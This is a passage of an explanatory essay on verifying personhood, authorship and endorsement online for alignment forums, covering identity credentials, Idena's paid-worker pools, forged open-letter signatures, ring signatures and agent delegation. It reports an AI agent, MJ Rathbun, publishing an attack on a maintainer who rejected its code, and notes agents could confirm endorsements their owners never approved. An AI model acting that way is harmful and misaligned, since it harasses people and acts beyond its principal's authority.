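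Adler and colleagues based their case on the fact that AI in 2024 could not pass as a person offline or defeat the best cryptography. The second limit looks less safe since the announcements of December 2026. If an issuer's list consists of elliptic-curve public keys, anyone who finds a practical way to recover the private keys could compute every holder's nullifier at every site and link old accounts that had seemed unconnected. An early timestamp can help protect an old signature, but it wouldn't prevent this linking. An issuer starting now should therefore build its commitments and nullifiers from hash functions and use a proof system designed to be post-quantum.

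### What the tag would show about Larch_2

Suppose LessWrong had recorded a nullifier for Larch's account years ago, and Larch_2 now offers to prove personhood. If Larch_2 gives a fresh proof with the same tag, 9, the new account belongs to whoever holds Larch's credential, and the story about the lost password is believable. The moderators could then restore the old account.

An impostor can be a real person with a valid credential. If the impostor's secret is 5, the tag is 2, the remainder of 6⁵ (7,776). The forum would correctly label Larch_2 a verified person, even though the retraction was forged. But a tag of 2 doesn't prove forgery, because the real Larch might have enrolled again after losing the phone or used another issuer.

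| Question | What a valid credential shows |
|---|---|
| Continuity | The same credential is behind two accounts or visits on one site, if the tags match |
| Legal identity | Nothing |
| Personhood | A person enrolled, and the number of accounts per person has a limit |
| Authorship | Nothing |
| Endorsement | Nothing |

Some designs don't provide continuity even on one site. In the version of Porcelli's system that could run on the first EU wallets, people spend anonymous single-use tokens, and a site can't tell whether today's visitor also came yesterday. People can read in private this way, but they can't build a reputation. Other systems change everyone's nullifier each month, which limits the damage from a leak, but Larch's tag in March wouldn't match the one in April.

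If Larch only wants to show that new posts come from the same person as earlier ones, an ordinary signing key is simpler, needs no issuer and works on every site. The credential is more useful against the twenty accounts that say Larch confirmed the bug. If the forum accepts only one issuer and allows one account per credential, either the accounts belong to twenty people or someone obtained twenty people's credentials.

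## Why personhood credentials have spread slowly

In August 2024, Adler and colleagues urged governments and technologists to invest in personhood credentials and encourage sites to adopt them. More than two years later, none of LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, the EA Forum, arXiv or OpenReview has announced that it accepts them, so a researcher who got one today would have nowhere in the field to use it.

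### World's 18 million users

The largest issuer is World, which was called Worldcoin until October 2024. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded it, and the company Tools for Humanity develops it. To enrol, people look into an Orb, a device roughly the size of a football that photographs their irises. If nobody has enrolled with those irises before, they get a World ID, which they can use at different sites without letting the sites link their visits. Many have also received World's cryptocurrency.

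In 2021 World set a target of a billion users. Protos' *World Network is still 988 million sign-ups short* (2025) reports that World had verified 6 million people by July 2024 and 11.64 million eight months later. Protos calculated that at that pace, about 705,000 people a month, World would take another 117 years to reach its target.

Enrolment has since slowed. Eightco (2025), a company that invests in World's cryptocurrency, reported a total enrolment of 16.9 million people as of September 2025 and a goal of 100 million within 12 months. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* put the total at more than 18 million. World had therefore added at most about 2 million people in ten months. At 200,000 a month, it would take more than 400 years to reach a billion.

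Some of World's published totals are much higher because they include people whose eyes have never been scanned by an Orb. In July 2026, Eightco (2026) counted 39 million who had "joined" the network. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* found that 13.75 million of the 26.1 million World IDs in April 2025 were unverified.

World also offers weaker checks. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that users can take a selfie, submit a government document or visit an Orb, and that each site chooses which level to require. A forum that accepted selfies would get little protection. Adler and colleagues had already recommended that standards bodies reconsider their confidence in selfie checks, because AI can fake them.

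Several well-known companies have signed up. By April 2026, Tinder was expanding a Japanese trial to the US, and Docusign was testing World ID to confirm that a person is behind a signature. In October, Zoom made its World ID check generally available. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) describes a blue badge that signals that a caller is human and is who they claim to be. But an Orb doesn't check anyone's name, so an iris scan alone can't show that a caller is Dr X.

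Nusca also lists Bain Capital and the fund manager VanEck among the companies adopting the technology, but Abrams (2026), in *World launches World ID suite for banks*, calls them "design partners" and notes that World didn't name a bank that had started using the product. Tools for Humanity had laid off staff in June, as TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026) reports.

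### What regulators objected to

Authorities in several countries have restricted World's scanning, for reasons that have little to do with its cryptography.

| Place and date | Action | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 2023 and 2025 | The government suspended scanning, and a court later ordered World to delete the data | No proper assessment of the privacy risks, and consent obtained through payment |
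| Spain, March 2024 | A ban of up to three months | Complaints about poor information, scans of minors and no way to withdraw consent |
| Hong Kong, May 2024 | An order to stop scanning | World collected more than it needed and could keep images for ten years |
| Bavaria, December 2024 | An order to offer proper deletion | EU data protection law |
| Brazil, January 2025 | A ban on paying for scans | Payment could interfere with free consent |
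| Philippines, October 2025 | An order to suspend operations | Invalid consent, partly because of payment |

World gave cryptocurrency to people who enrolled. This gave them a reason to sign up before many sites accepted a World ID, but it also made regulators doubt that they had consented freely. Poorer people had the strongest reason to take the money. In February 2026, Biometric Update reported a digital rights activist's view that World's success in Latin America rested on "dubious grounds".

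World's defenders say it keeps no central database of identities and encrypts what it records. Tiago Sada, chief product officer at Tools for Humanity, told Fortune that "everything is open source and auditable". This is a reasonable response to the worry that two sites could link a person's accounts, but it doesn't address regulators' objections to how World persuaded people to be scanned.

Other identity companies have had similar trouble. Spain's data protection agency fined Yoti, a British company, €950,000 over biometric data. Yoti stopped offering its app to new Spanish users in September while it appealed (Rijo, 2026, *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain*).

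People have also sold World accounts. In May 2023, the Chinese cryptocurrency outlet BlockBeats reported that buyers in China could get one for $30 or less from sellers in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. A site can make this harder by requiring a fresh face check, as Zoom does, so the person who enrolled has to be there each time. Someone renting accounts would then have to pay people to show their faces repeatedly, which is close to what happened at Idena.

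### Idena's hidden pools

Idena, launched in August 2019, required all its users to log in at the same moment every one to three weeks and solve six picture puzzles in two minutes. It used no iris scans or identity documents. Ohlhaver and colleagues found that bots failed to get through during the period they studied, up to May 2022. A very quick person might manage two accounts, or in rare cases three.

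Idena also defended against account sales by locking 20% of each account's earnings inside the account. Anyone with the private key could withdraw that money, but doing so would destroy the account's verified status. A buyer therefore couldn't trust a seller, who might keep a copy of the key and withdraw the money after the sale.

Operators got around this by hiring people instead of buying their accounts. The workers solved the puzzles, often through altered software that hid the keys from the workers, and the operators collected the rewards. One Russian operator admitted to having more than 500 workers, and an Indonesian operator had over 1,400 paid accounts.

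Ohlhaver and colleagues searched Idena's public transaction records for signs that somebody other than the account holders had the keys, such as many accounts sending money to the same wallet at the same time. They examined all 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts and found such signs in every one. Some pools also sent money to each other, and grouping these together left 23 separate operators.

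| Measurement, May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The 23 operators | at least 40% | about 48% |
| The three largest operators | about 19% | about 24% |
| People running their own accounts | 27% | 18% |

Less than a year earlier, people running their own accounts had made up 62% of the network. Nearly all the growth since then had come from large pools, though the number of people running their own accounts hadn't collapsed.

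The transaction records can't show what the workers understood or agreed to. Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that most were "puppets", partly because pools that had to answer to their members would have advertised, and some members would have complained. That inference is weaker than the measurements, and two of the three researchers, one of them an Idena founder, held Idena's tokens. But a forum relying on these credentials would have a problem whether or not the workers were puppets, because 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts, each of which had passed a test for being a separate person.

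Idena limited the voting power of people who controlled many accounts. From March 2021, accounts could openly join a pool, which saved the operator the cost of running software for each one, but the whole pool got a single vote. By May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts held 61% of the accounts but only 2.4% of the votes. A research forum couldn't easily copy this because it has no comparable savings to offer people for admitting that they control many accounts.

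### BrightID and Proof of Humanity

Two other projects rely on people's judgement of one another. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) reviewed this approach. BrightID uses a network of social connections to show that someone is unique without collecting personal data. Proof of Humanity combines vouching with a video that each applicant submits to a registry. Neither has come close to World's size. The video requirement is also a poor fit for Larch, some of whose readers might recognise a face or a voice.

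### The EU's wallets are late

The EU's digital identity wallets could eventually reach far more people than World, because every member country must offer one by 24 December 2026. In mid-September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three of the 27 countries had done so. On 2 December, a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), which adds that the European Commission is still working on the certification requirements. Both accounts may be correct if the early wallets still need certification.

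EU law requires the wallets to let users create pseudonyms, and sites must accept a pseudonym unless the law requires them to identify the user. In principle, Larch could therefore log in to a forum with a wallet without giving a legal name.

An EU digital identity wallet doesn't yet limit its owner to a single account. Most countries haven't launched one, so there is little practical experience with pseudonyms. In September, Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) still asked whether the EU could build an untraceable digital ID.

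### Reddit checks only suspicious accounts

Among large discussion platforms, Reddit has come closest to checking for personhood. In March 2026 it announced that it would ask some accounts to prove that a person was behind them. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) points out that Reddit does this only when it suspects a bot, so an account that behaves plausibly is never checked.

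Reddit doesn't appear to have published how many accounts failed its checks or what effect the checks had, but the price of fake votes is some evidence of that effect. In November, Novaknown found a seller advertising upvotes at $0.02 each and estimated that about 40 cents' worth could lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote. An advertised price doesn't prove that the votes survive Reddit's filters, but they should have cost more if the checks had made fake accounts scarce.

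In October, Reddit also announced that visitors would have to log in to read the site. Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026) reports that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wants to curb unauthorised scraping and automated traffic. Logging in doesn't require proof of being a person, so someone can still open a hundred accounts.

### What 100 false accounts would cost

Suppose someone wants to use 100 accounts to post that Larch confirmed the bug. If the forum requires only an email address, the accounts cost almost nothing. At Reddit prices, one vote from each of 100 accounts would cost $2.

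If the forum requires a personhood credential, the attacker has to pay 100 people. The lowest estimate is based on wages. Each round of Idena's test took about 15 minutes including preparation, and Ohlhaver and colleagues put the median hourly wage at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, two countries where they confirmed pools of paid workers. Idena's rewards give a higher estimate, because workers who understood the system could have kept the whole reward. From 2020 to May 2022, the reward ranged from $1.60 to $98 per round, with a median of $14. The last row uses the $25 median price from the marketplace where AI agents hire people for small jobs.

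| Price per person | 100 people, one check | 100 people, a check every two weeks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian wage, $0.18 | $18 | $468 |
| Russian wage, about $0.55 | $55 | $1,417 |
| Lowest Idena reward, $1.60 | $160 | $4,160 |
| Median Idena reward, $14 | $1,400 | $36,400 |
| Small job, $25 | $2,500 | $65,000 |

None of these figures is a quoted price for renting an account on a research forum, and the wage rows leave out the cost of recruiting and managing people. For a single check, a cost between $160 and $2,500 seems realistic. That would deter a bored troll or someone with a grudge and no money, but not an industry campaign or a government.

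Regular checks make fake accounts much harder to maintain, but they also burden everyone else. If a forum with 300 active members tested everyone for 15 minutes every two weeks, its members would spend 1,950 hours a year on these checks, roughly the hours of a full-time job. Few researchers would put up with their share of that.

### Which explanations fit the record

One explanation is that sites and users are waiting for each other, much as they did with PGP signatures. Axios cites a Wall Street Journal estimate that World had about 1.1 million users in North America. That is at most 0.3% of the population, so a forum with 300 active members in North America would have about one World user. Alignment researchers may be unusually likely to have tried an Orb, since many live in or near San Francisco. But even if they were ten times as likely as other North Americans to be users, requiring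 a World ID would shut out 97% of the forum.

Famous partners alone don't seem to make personhood credentials spread quickly. World had 17.9 million users in April 2026, when it announced or expanded a string of partnerships. Three months later it reported only "more than 18 million". Most of the partnerships were trials or optional features. People can use Tinder and Zoom without a World ID, so they have no pressing reason to find an Orb.

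Distrust of biometrics has clearly hurt World, and regulators' orders stopped it from enrolling people in some places. But that distrust can't fully explain why personhood credentials have spread slowly. Idena and BrightID didn't scan anyone's eyes, and Idena never had more than 15,778 accounts. If fear of iris scans were the main obstacle, one of the alternatives should have done better than World.

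Access is also a problem. According to Solon (2025), 1,500 Orbs were in circulation in June 2025, with plans to ship 12,000 more within a year. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that the app's proof of being human still requires a visit to an Orb. World has promised that most people in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles will soon be within 5 to 10 minutes of one, but that doesn't help a researcher in a small town in Finland. Limited access is a good reason for an international forum not to require the credential, but it doesn't explain why so few people who live near an Orb have used it.

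Renting of credentials explains even less about the number of users. At Idena, renting increased enrolment, because operators recruited people who would never have joined otherwise. Renting may have made sites more reluctant to rely on the credentials, but no site seems to have given this as its reason for not using them. World could have the same problem without outsiders noticing, since they discovered Idena's pools only because its transactions were public.

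The best explanation for slow adoption by research forums is that they seldom need to check whether a user is a real person. Larch's readers mainly care whether new work comes from the same author as before, and a signing key is enough to show that. arXiv's new endorsement rule is aimed at poor papers, most of which presumably come from real people. The people who impersonated reviewers on OpenReview could each have obtained a valid credential. A limit of one account per person would only have stopped some of them from making several profiles.

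A credential would help more against a crowd of fake accounts, but nobody seems to have documented such an attack on an alignment forum. Moderators may have missed one, but they are unlikely to require a credential that would shut out most of their members to prevent a problem they haven't seen.

### Whether demand is about to rise

Defenders of personhood credentials can reply that the record so far comes from a period when few people needed them. AI agents that can run a convincing account for months are recent, and a forum that waits for an attack may have to choose a system in a hurry. Adler and colleagues warned that institutions caught unprepared might turn to identity systems that link everything people do online to their legal names, and a credential that hides the name would clearly be better than that.

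The traffic figures are less persuasive than they look. Eightco (2026) says bots now make about 58% of web requests, but Eightco owns roughly 9% of the World cryptocurrency in circulation, so it profits if people believe proof of personhood is becoming essential. More importantly, automated requests include search engines indexing pages and agents doing tasks for their owners, and most don't involve a bot posing as a person in a discussion. Reddit's decision to require logins is better evidence of real pressure, because Reddit is likely to lose some visitors as a result.

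The privacy technology has improved. In September 2026, World released free software for making zero-knowledge proofs on phones. *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* (McConvey, 2026) describes it as suitable for age checks and digital identity. Such tools matter most where they let people prove something from a document they already have, because then nobody needs to visit an Orb or accept payment for a scan.

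They could also break the deadlock between sites and users. Adler and colleagues suggested building personhood credentials on top of existing ones such as digital driving licences. If most Europeans eventually have a wallet for banking or government services, a forum could accept it without asking its members to enrol in anything new. The EU would first have to change the wallets so that each person gets only one pseudonym per site, and Larch would have to trust a government not to find out which pseudonym Larch was using.

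## Confirming what someone endorsed

Even if every account on LessWrong belonged to exactly one person, readers wouldn't know whether Larch agreed with the retraction. The obvious way to find out is to ask, but people often don't, and it is getting harder to be sure who is answering.

### Quotations nobody said

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project wants a human involved in new contributions. The agent then published a 1,100-word attack on him. Daring Fireball's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Benj Edwards After He Published Story* (2026) reports that the technology site Ars Technica covered the dispute on 13 February. Its article attributed several sentences to Shambaugh's blog. Shambaugh points out in *An AI Agent Published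 a Hit Piece on Me* that he never wrote them and that Ars Technica hadn't contacted him.

404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces one of the invented sentences, which was about "the boundary between human intent and machine output". Shambaugh had been writing about much the same thing, so a reader who knew his views would have had little reason to doubt that the sentence was his.

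Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot had made up the quotations because it couldn't read his blog, which blocks AI tools. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* quotes a different explanation from Benj Edwards, the reporter responsible. Edwards had tried an AI tool meant to extract exact quotations, but it refused to process Shambaugh's post because the post described harassment. He pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why. He was ill and in a hurry, and he mistook ChatGPT's paraphrase for Shambaugh's words. If this is right, the quotations were wrong even though ChatGPT had the full text.

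Ars Technica retracted the article and apologised. It later fired Edwards, as OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026) records.

Three checks would have caught the error:

- **Search the source for the exact words.** This takes seconds for a blog post, and a paraphrase fails immediately. A program could do it for every quotation in a draft, as long as it ignores the difference between straight and curly quotation marks.
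- **Keep the evidence with the draft.** Each quotation gets a link to a saved copy of the page or the time in a recording, so an editor can check it without asking the reporter.
- **Ask the person.** The reporter sends the quotations, with the sentences around them, to an address found independently.

The first would have been enough here. The third also works for interviews that never took place and for real words in a misleading context. Some journalists dislike showing quotations to sources, who may try to withdraw something embarrassing, but they can ask only whether the words are accurate. Larch could answer with a signed statement.

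Shambaugh also asked Ars Technica to restore the article's text and give the specific reason for retracting it. Some readers had taken the retraction to mean that the story of the agent was false.

### False names on open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a letter asking AI companies to pause training models larger than GPT-4 for six months. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop Dangerous AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reports that the early signatories included impostors posing as Sam Altman, Yann LeCun (then Meta's chief AI scientist) and Xi Jinping, whose entry misspelled "People's Republic".

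The Future of Life Institute told Pirate Wires that the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates on its open letter were fake, and that it had removed them and tightened its vetting (*"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*). Altman's name then reappeared. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that people shared the letter before its planned release, and that some maliciously added names. The institute stopped displaying new signatures until its checkers could catch up.

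Checking names before they go on a list of signatories is safer than deleting false ones afterwards. In the LessWrong discussion *FLI open letter*, a commenter who had helped run an earlier petition said that one of its two organisers had read every name before it was added, checking for new ones every hour or two. The commenter noted that LeCun had already heard about his supposed signature, so most of the damage was done.

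Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which Altman did sign. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center verified signatories by email confirmation or personal contact.

### Employees who sign anonymously

An organiser can't simply publish every name when some signers are criticising their employer. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had 13 signers from AI companies, six of them anonymous. The letter listed four of the six as current OpenAI employees and two as former ones. Its website doesn't explain how anyone checked this. Readers presumably trusted the seven named signers, who would have damaged their own reputations by inventing colleagues.

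That kind of trust is harder to extend to hundreds of people. In 2026, Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to refuse the US Department of War's demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that the letter had over 450 signatures, about half of them anonymous, and that all were verified as coming from current employees.

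A larger letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July and asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development if necessary. The copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on 28 July (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. Two days later, Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) put the total at 1,273 "verified signatories". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) names several prominent signers but doesn't describe how the organisers verified the rest.

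"Verified" could mean that an organiser knows the signer personally, has looked at a staff badge, or has received one confirmation click from a work email address. These checks differ in how easy they are to cheat and in how much the organiser knows about signers who asked to stay anonymous.

### How to collect signatures

An organiser could avoid most of these problems with four steps:

1. **Freeze the text.** The organiser publishes the final wording and its hash before collecting names. The organisers of *Space Science is for Everyone* (2025), a letter about US space science, changed a bullet point the day after they wrote it. They marked the change openly, but anyone who signed on the first day had agreed to different wording. After a change of substance, the organiser should ask everyone again and remove those who don't reply.
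2. **Confirm through a second channel before publishing a name.** Leiden Declaration's *Verify by Email* describes a single-use link that expires after 20 minutes, and a badge for signers with institutional addresses. This shows that somebody controls the inbox. But a forger who types "Sam Altman" can supply their own address, so the organiser has to contact well-known people at an address found elsewhere.
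3. **Publish the method.** The Future of Life Institute now puts every signature through an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and human review. It marks a signature as "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the signer or the signer has declared their support publicly online.
4. **Allow withdrawal.** The form in Leiden Declaration's *Report* covers impersonation and problems with withdrawing. A report starts a review but doesn't remove the signature by itself, which stops opponents from deleting real names with false complaints. Anonymous signers need a random withdrawal code when they sign, because they can't later prove who they are without giving up their anonymity.

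The names of people who withdraw will still be on copies that others have saved, like the one from 28 July. The organiser should therefore publish the date of each withdrawal instead of silently deleting the name, unless the signer was never genuine or asks for deletion.

Some organisers ask signers to evaluate one another. The number of checkers then grows with the list, but fake signers can approve each other unless the organiser limits how much each new signer's opinion counts.

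### Auditing 2,000 signatures

Suppose a letter has 2,000 named signatures and a journalist wants to know how many are false. The journalist picks 150 at random, finds an independent address for each person and asks whether they signed. All 150 say yes.

If all 150 names in a random sample of the 2,000 signatures prove genuine, up to about 40 of the 2,000 could still be false, at 95% confidence. If 40 signatures, or 2%, were false, each name in the sample would have a 98% chance of being genuine, and the chance that all 150 were genuine would be 0.98^150, or about 4.8%. With more false signatures, that chance would be even lower.

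A quick way to get this figure is to divide 3 by the number of names checked, which gives 3/150, or 2%. Cutting the limit to 20 false signatures would take about 300 checks. If the journalist had found one false name among the 150, the limit would have been about 3.2%, or 63 signatures.

People who don't reply are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. If only 120 of the 150 replied, the journalist couldn't just leave out the other 30, because anyone a forger had invented would be among them. Counting all 30 as false would be far too pessimistic. The journalist should phone them or ask their colleagues, then report how many are still unconfirmed.

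An audit is also unlikely to catch a forged signature from a prominent person, which does the most harm. A sample of 150 would include a forged Altman signature only 7.5% of the time, and that one forgery would embarrass the organisers more than 40 fake graduate students would. The organisers should check every prominent name and sample the rest. Outsiders can't sample anonymous signers, so the organisers would have to let a trusted auditor contact those signers or use a form of proof that needs no names.

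### Signing as one of a group

Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman described such a proof in *How to Leak a Secret* (2001). In a ring signature, the signer combines their own private key with other people's public keys. Readers can verify that one member of the group signed, but can't tell which. The other members don't have to agree to take part, or even know about it.

In a toy version, Tom wants to sign as one of three employees. Their public keys are the numbers in the table, each used with the power 3, and Tom's private key is 7. The letter's hash is 60. A valid signature is a set of three numbers whose cubes, when divided by the matching keys, leave remainders that add up to 60.

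Tom picks random numbers for his colleagues, 2 for Priya and 5 for Mei. Their remainders are 8 and 23, which add up to 31, so his own has to be 29. Only someone with his private key can easily find a number that gives that remainder. To find one, Tom raises 29 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 17.

| Employee | Public key | Number in the signature | Its cube | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
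| Priya | 55 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Tom | 33 | 17 | 4,913 | 29 |
| Mei | 51 | 5 | 125 | 23 |

The remainders add up to 60, so the signature is valid. Priya or Mei could have produced the same three numbers by starting from the other two, so the signature doesn't reveal that Tom made it. The real scheme uses huge keys and combines the results in a more complicated way, because simple addition would make forgery easier when the group is large.

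Someone who could break RSA could forge new signatures of this original kind, but still couldn't work out who made an existing one. However, Tom could sign a hundred times and look like a hundred colleagues. Later versions, called linkable ring signatures, prevent this by adding a tag that is the same each time a person signs. The tag depends on the private key, so anyone who later recovers the keys could use it to identify the signers.

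The main practical obstacle is that most employees have no published key. Tom could build a group from the keys on his colleagues' GitHub accounts. Readers would have to check that every key belongs to an employee, because any outsider in the group could be the signer.

### Proving a work email address

Nearly everyone at an AI laboratory has a work email address. Most companies' mail servers digitally sign outgoing messages, using a standard called DKIM, and publish the key for checking the signatures. Tom can make a zero-knowledge proof that he has a recent email with a valid signature from the laboratory's server, without showing the email or his address. Open-source software such as ZK Email does this.

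The basic proof is too weak for an open letter, because anyone who has received an email from an employee also has a signed message. The organiser should require a signed message that contains a code specific to the letter. Tom can send this message from his work account to his personal one, but his employer's server will then have a record of it, and an employer who knows what the codes look like could search for them. The employer also controls the signing key, so it could sign messages from any number of imaginary employees to discredit the letter.

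Preventing double signatures is also awkward. The software could publish a hash of each signer's address and reject repeats, but the employer could quickly hash its list of staff addresses and identify the signers. Adding a random secret to each hash would prevent this, but Tom could then sign twice with two secrets. A personhood credential or a separate issuer could enforce one signature per person, but would require another enrolment.

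Related tools cover more than one-off letters. Nekrasov, Iland and colleagues built a system (*SecurePost*, 2017) that lets members of a verified group post anonymously on social media and lets the group revoke a member's key. The Wispy protocol (Shroyer, *Wispy*) adds anonymous polls, which laboratory staff could use to show how many of them agree with a statement.

### How large the group has to be

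Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 employees and four sign a letter anonymously. If all the employees were equally likely to have signed, the chance that any particular one did would be 0.2%. But if managers think only 40 people would have signed such a letter, the chance for each of them is 10%. If 30 of the 40 then sign under their own names, only ten suspects are left, and the chance for each rises to 40%.

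Keeping it below 2% would take at least 200 plausible signers. Cryptography can't increase the number of plausible signers, so anyone who signs a letter about a project known to 15 people will have little anonymity. The organiser can help by showing only the company's name, without job titles or teams, and by publishing anonymous signatures in batches so that nobody can match them with the times people were online.

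An organiser who checks badges or work addresses by hand knows who signed, and a hacker, a court order or a careless volunteer could then reveal the names. With a ring signature or a zero-knowledge proof, the organiser doesn't need the names but may still see each signer's internet address, browser type and time of signing. Signers can lower the risk of being identified by using the Tor network and a personal device, and by leaving the comment box empty, since a model may recognise their writing.

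### When a model drafts the text

Signing a letter that somebody else drafted is a normal way to endorse it, and few people object that most signatories didn't write it. AI-drafted posts are more controversial. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) argues that people shouldn't share a model's text as though someone had written it.

He argues that readers want more than a set of sentences. When Larch asserts that a test doesn't work, readers assume that Larch has reasons, will answer questions about them and will lose some reputation if the claim is wrong. They can also ask where Larch got the idea. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of David, who wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both heard this from Eve, David has one source, not two, and he can find that out only by tracing each claim back to a person.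 A model's summary of what people generally think can't be traced this way.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that an author who hasn't investigated something surprising in a model's text doesn't know enough to post it, while an author who has investigated it could write something better. He thinks current models lack the relevant mental states, but his argument doesn't depend on that. Even if models had them, he says, the text still wouldn't be the testimony of the person who posted it.

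The second half of the dilemma is weak. Many people can check an argument competently but write badly, especially in a second language. Some claims also don't depend on testimony. One commenter on the essay imagined two posts, one consisting of a 2,000-digit number that disproves a famous mathematical conjecture and the other containing interviews with Vietnam veterans about human rights abuses. If a model had produced both, the interviews would be worthless, but the number would be as valuable as before because anyone can check it.

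Alignment posts usually contain some claims that readers can check and others that they have to take on trust. Readers can rerun Larch's code no matter who described it, but they have to take Larch's word for "I tried this on three other models and gave up". A model polishing a draft can easily add a sentence like that because it sounds natural. Authors should check every first-person statement against what they actually did.

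The strongest reply came from a researcher with several widely read posts, after LessWrong adopted rules based partly on this argument. The researcher dictates a rough draft, has a model turn it into prose using samples of earlier writing, and edits the result. They suggested a label with which authors could state that they stand by the content as much as if they had written it themselves, and said they would delete any false testimony the model had added. Standing by the content in this way is full endorsement, and if the label is true, it is hard to see what readers lose.

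A moderator accepted that this was roughly the right standard, but didn't trust people to judge whether they met it. He had been surprised by how bad they were at this, and expected them to get worse as models became more persuasive. He offered to let authors ask the moderators for a second opinion before publishing.

An example in the same discussion partly supports him. Another author had dictated two-thirds of a long series, had Claude clean up the transcripts and noticed nothing wrong. The author later reread them, found them "basically useless" and replaced almost every sentence, but mostly blamed the dictation, which had left too much unexplained for other readers. The author had misjudged whether the text was clear, which people who write every word themselves also do, and didn't report finding claims they disagreed with.

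Nobody seems to have measured how often authors wrongly think they endorse a model's text. But an editor can test a particular author by picking five claims from the draft at random and asking the author on a call to explain each one and say what would change their mind. An author who can't do this without a chatbot hasn't endorsed the draft in any sense that helps readers. Five good answers are reassuring but, as with the signatures, they don't show that the author endorses every sentence.

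### When an agent answers for its owner

The person running MJ Rathbun eventually came forward anonymously. In an account that Shambaugh published, the operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. When it reported other people's comments, the operator said, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not ordered the attack on Shambaugh or read it before it appeared.

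Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The best evidence that the agent acted without direction is the timing, because the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. But nobody has seen the operator's private instructions, and the operator had an obvious reason to play down their role.

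Before the operator appeared, Shambaugh had asked anyone who claimed the agent was theirs to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This is a good test of who controls an account, but it can't show that a person approved anything, because an agent with access to the account can also post a key.

MJ Rathbun had its own accounts, but some people connect an agent to their own inbox so that it can read and answer their mail. If Dr X has done this with a university account, the agent could open the confirmation email from a letter's organiser and click the link well within 20 minutes. The message would come from the right address and pass every technical check, and Dr X might never hear of the letter.

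This weakens the advice to confirm things by writing to an address found independently. Doing so still stops an impostor who has no access to Dr X's email, but a reply no longer shows that Dr X made the decision. For an important endorsement, the organiser should phone Dr X or ask a colleague to speak to them in person. Larch can keep the signing key on a USB device that signs only when somebody touches it. An agent can't touch the device, although Larch might still do so without reading the text.

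Shambaugh wants rules that make agents traceable to the people responsible for them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a technical way to do this by extending the systems that let people log in to one website with an account from another. The user issues a signed credential that identifies the agent and states what it may do, and a website can check the credential before accepting the agent's action. Websites could combine this with Adler and colleagues' idea of linking agents to personhood credentials.

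Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, applies signed delegation to shopping. A buyer who is present signs the exact contents of the basket, and a buyer who will be absent signs instructions in advance, including limits such as a maximum price. Endorsements need the same distinction, because signing the exact text shows approval of it, while signing general instructions shows only that the agent had permission to act.

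Larch could publish a delegation like this, signed with the main key:

```
Agent key: [fingerprint]
May: arrange meetings, fix broken links in my posts
May not: sign letters, retract claims, state my views
Expires: 1 March 2027
```

The agent would sign with its own key and never have access to Larch's. If it posted a retraction, readers could see that Larch hadn't authorised that. Forums would have to show which key signed a post, and Larch would need a way to cancel the delegation before it expired.

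The wording of the permission matters at least as much as the signature. MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to blog about its work and answer comments on its own, and an angry post about a rejected code change arguably fits those instructions. A signed copy of the instructions would have helped identify who was responsible, but it wouldn't have prevented the post.

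## Running a forum where authorship is uncertain

Moderators can't phone every author to confirm that a post states their views. LessWrong and the EA Forum instead use software to look for AI writing, but they handle the results differently.

### What the two forums do

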